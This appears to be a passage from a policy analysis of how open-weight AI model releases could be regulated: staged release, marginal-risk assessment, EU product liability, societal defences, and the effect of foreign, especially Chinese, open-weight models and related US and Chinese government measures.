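Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models and sells a service for fine-tuning them, described a longer path in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. A model might start with a limited group of users, move to monitored public access and eventually reach open weights. Defenders would get access first to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers.

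The company would "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and does not promise that every model will reach the last stage. Once society was better prepared, it would reconsider a model it had held back. It acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step or stop the process. Without such criteria, a developer using staged release could keep a model closed indefinitely while calling it open, or publish it on a fixed date regardless of the evidence.

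Özcan and colleagues also proposed a tiered approach to open release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests setting stricter conditions for more advanced systems and, in future, releasing some weights only to verified users.

### Judging by marginal risk

Some people would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. They see little point in forbidding a developer to publish something that anyone can already download. Kapoor and colleagues set out steps for assessing the marginal risk of a particular danger. The assessor first identifies the threat, then considers how great the risk and how good the defences would be without open models. The assessor next examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, and considers how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties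 and assumptions.

Fraudulent emails, for example, existed long before language models, and email filters already catch many of them. The assessor therefore has to show not only that an open-weight model can write a convincing one, but that it would cause more fraud than existing tools do, after allowing for the filters. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven types of misuse in 2024 and found that most studies had not clearly made such a comparison.

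Thinking Machines used this reasoning when it published the models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models in tests of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

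The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Suppose an open-weight model is as good at hacking as a hosted model that blocks most hacking requests. The open-weight model adds nothing if the assessor compares only their abilities, but it may add a great deal compared with what criminals can get the hosted model to do. DeepSeek compares its candidates with both open-weight and closed models, which is safer than choosing whichever comparison makes the candidate look better.

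Marginal risk also can't be the only test, because small increases in risk add up, as the OpenAI researchers who tested gpt-oss warned. The test also favors later releases, because the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability needs a strong justification, while a competitor that releases a model with the same ability a month later needs almost none. This is partly unavoidable, because stopping the competitor would do little to reduce the danger.

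### Relying on liability

Legislators could also let developers release any model they like but make them pay for harm they should have prevented. Supporters argue that developers know their models better than regulators do, so developers who expect to pay for harm will take suitable precautions. Victims also receive compensation, which a fine paid to the government doesn't provide.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect results from a missing safety update while the product was still within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. A commercial developer that could publish corrected weights but doesn't might therefore be liable, even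 though it can't make anyone install them. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. It is unclear whether a model counts as defective if it follows a criminal's instructions after someone else has removed its safeguards. The victim may not even know which model the criminal used.

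Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing €10 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is €100 million, but a developer with only €50 million has an expected loss of €500,000. It might decide that a €5 million safety test isn't worth the money, although society would gain from it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference if insurers were willing to cover such a risk.

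### Strengthening society's defences

If nobody can take a model back, society can try to limit the harm it does. Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 for this purpose, arguing that open models are "defensive assets, not liabilities". Security teams can inspect these models, adapt them and run them on their own machines during an attack. Thinking Machines also sees preparing society as part of a safe release.

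Better defences have an advantage over every rule on developers, because they also protect against stolen weights, foreign models and criminals who use no AI. A company that fixes security flaws in its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that make DNA to order. These checks could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence even if a model had designed it.

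But defences take time and money, and the people who benefit from publishing a model don't usually pay for them. A small hospital can't redesign its network every time a developer releases new weights. Amodei's example of biology is also a reason for caution, since a new vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone than a file does. Stronger defences can raise the level of capability that is safe to publish, but developers still need some other way to judge whether society has reached that level.

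### One model under different rules

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that is as good at hacking as the best open-weight model. A modified version of it is better at biology than any open-weight model, though it can't yet guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The table shows what each approach might require.

| Approach | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Exemption for open models | The company may publish at once |
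| Ban above a danger threshold | The company may publish if the threshold is the ability to guide a novice and the tests reliably show that the model is below it |
| Stricter tests and staged release | The company hosts the model first, gives biosecurity experts access and publishes only if the evidence supports it |
| Marginal risk | The hacking ability is probably acceptable; the biological ability needs a separate justification |
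| Liability | The company may publish, but may have to compensate victims who can prove their case |
| Stronger defences | The decision depends partly on whether DNA companies screen their orders |

Legislators could combine these approaches by setting an upper limit, requiring staged release for models close to it, using marginal risk to decide which models need little scrutiny, and keeping liability for developers who test carelessly. None of these rules would require a developer to recall copies from other people's computers.

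### Weights published in other countries

A national rule may have little effect if developers elsewhere publish comparable weights. This was a realistic concern for the United States in 2026. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. An American ban on publishing weaker models would not have reduced the capability of the best model an attacker could download.

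The effect of stopping an American release depends on when an equivalent foreign model comes out. If an American company would publish a model in March and a Chinese company would publish an equivalent one in July, stopping the American release gives defenders four more months to repair their systems. If the Chinese model is already public, stopping the American release gains almost nothing and sends American users to the Chinese model.

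MacCarthy rejects the claim that bans on published models are useless because criminals will ignore them. He compares such bans with gun control, which many governments enforce even though some people still get guns. The comparison is weak in one respect, because models, unlike guns, can be copied for free. He argues more persuasively that an American ban would apply to Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, making dangerous models harder to find and run. Khawam (2026) similarly thinks, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

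Whether a rule on foreign models makes sense also depends on its purpose. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They worried mainly about American dependence on Chinese technology and security weaknesses that ordinary tests might miss. They compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

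The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want the United States to build competitive open models. A government can enforce such restrictions because they apply to its own offices, contractors and infrastructure operators. As of October, the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

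These measures could reduce the harm to American organisations from a flawed or untrustworthy model, but would do little against deliberate misuse. Amodei made this point in July about proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that the people likely to carry out attacks are rarely legitimate American businesses. He thinks testing has to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He also thinks cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market, which would give foreign developers a commercial reason to take part.

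It is also less safe now to assume that Chinese companies will publish whatever American companies withhold. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Because anyone abroad can download published weights, an export ban on a model would in practice prohibit publishing it.

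Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although it still publishes smaller models. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, respectively, before release. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks the Chinese government increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets. If so, Chinese developers may keep their strongest models from the public while the state retains access. That would reduce the risk from criminals but not from the state.
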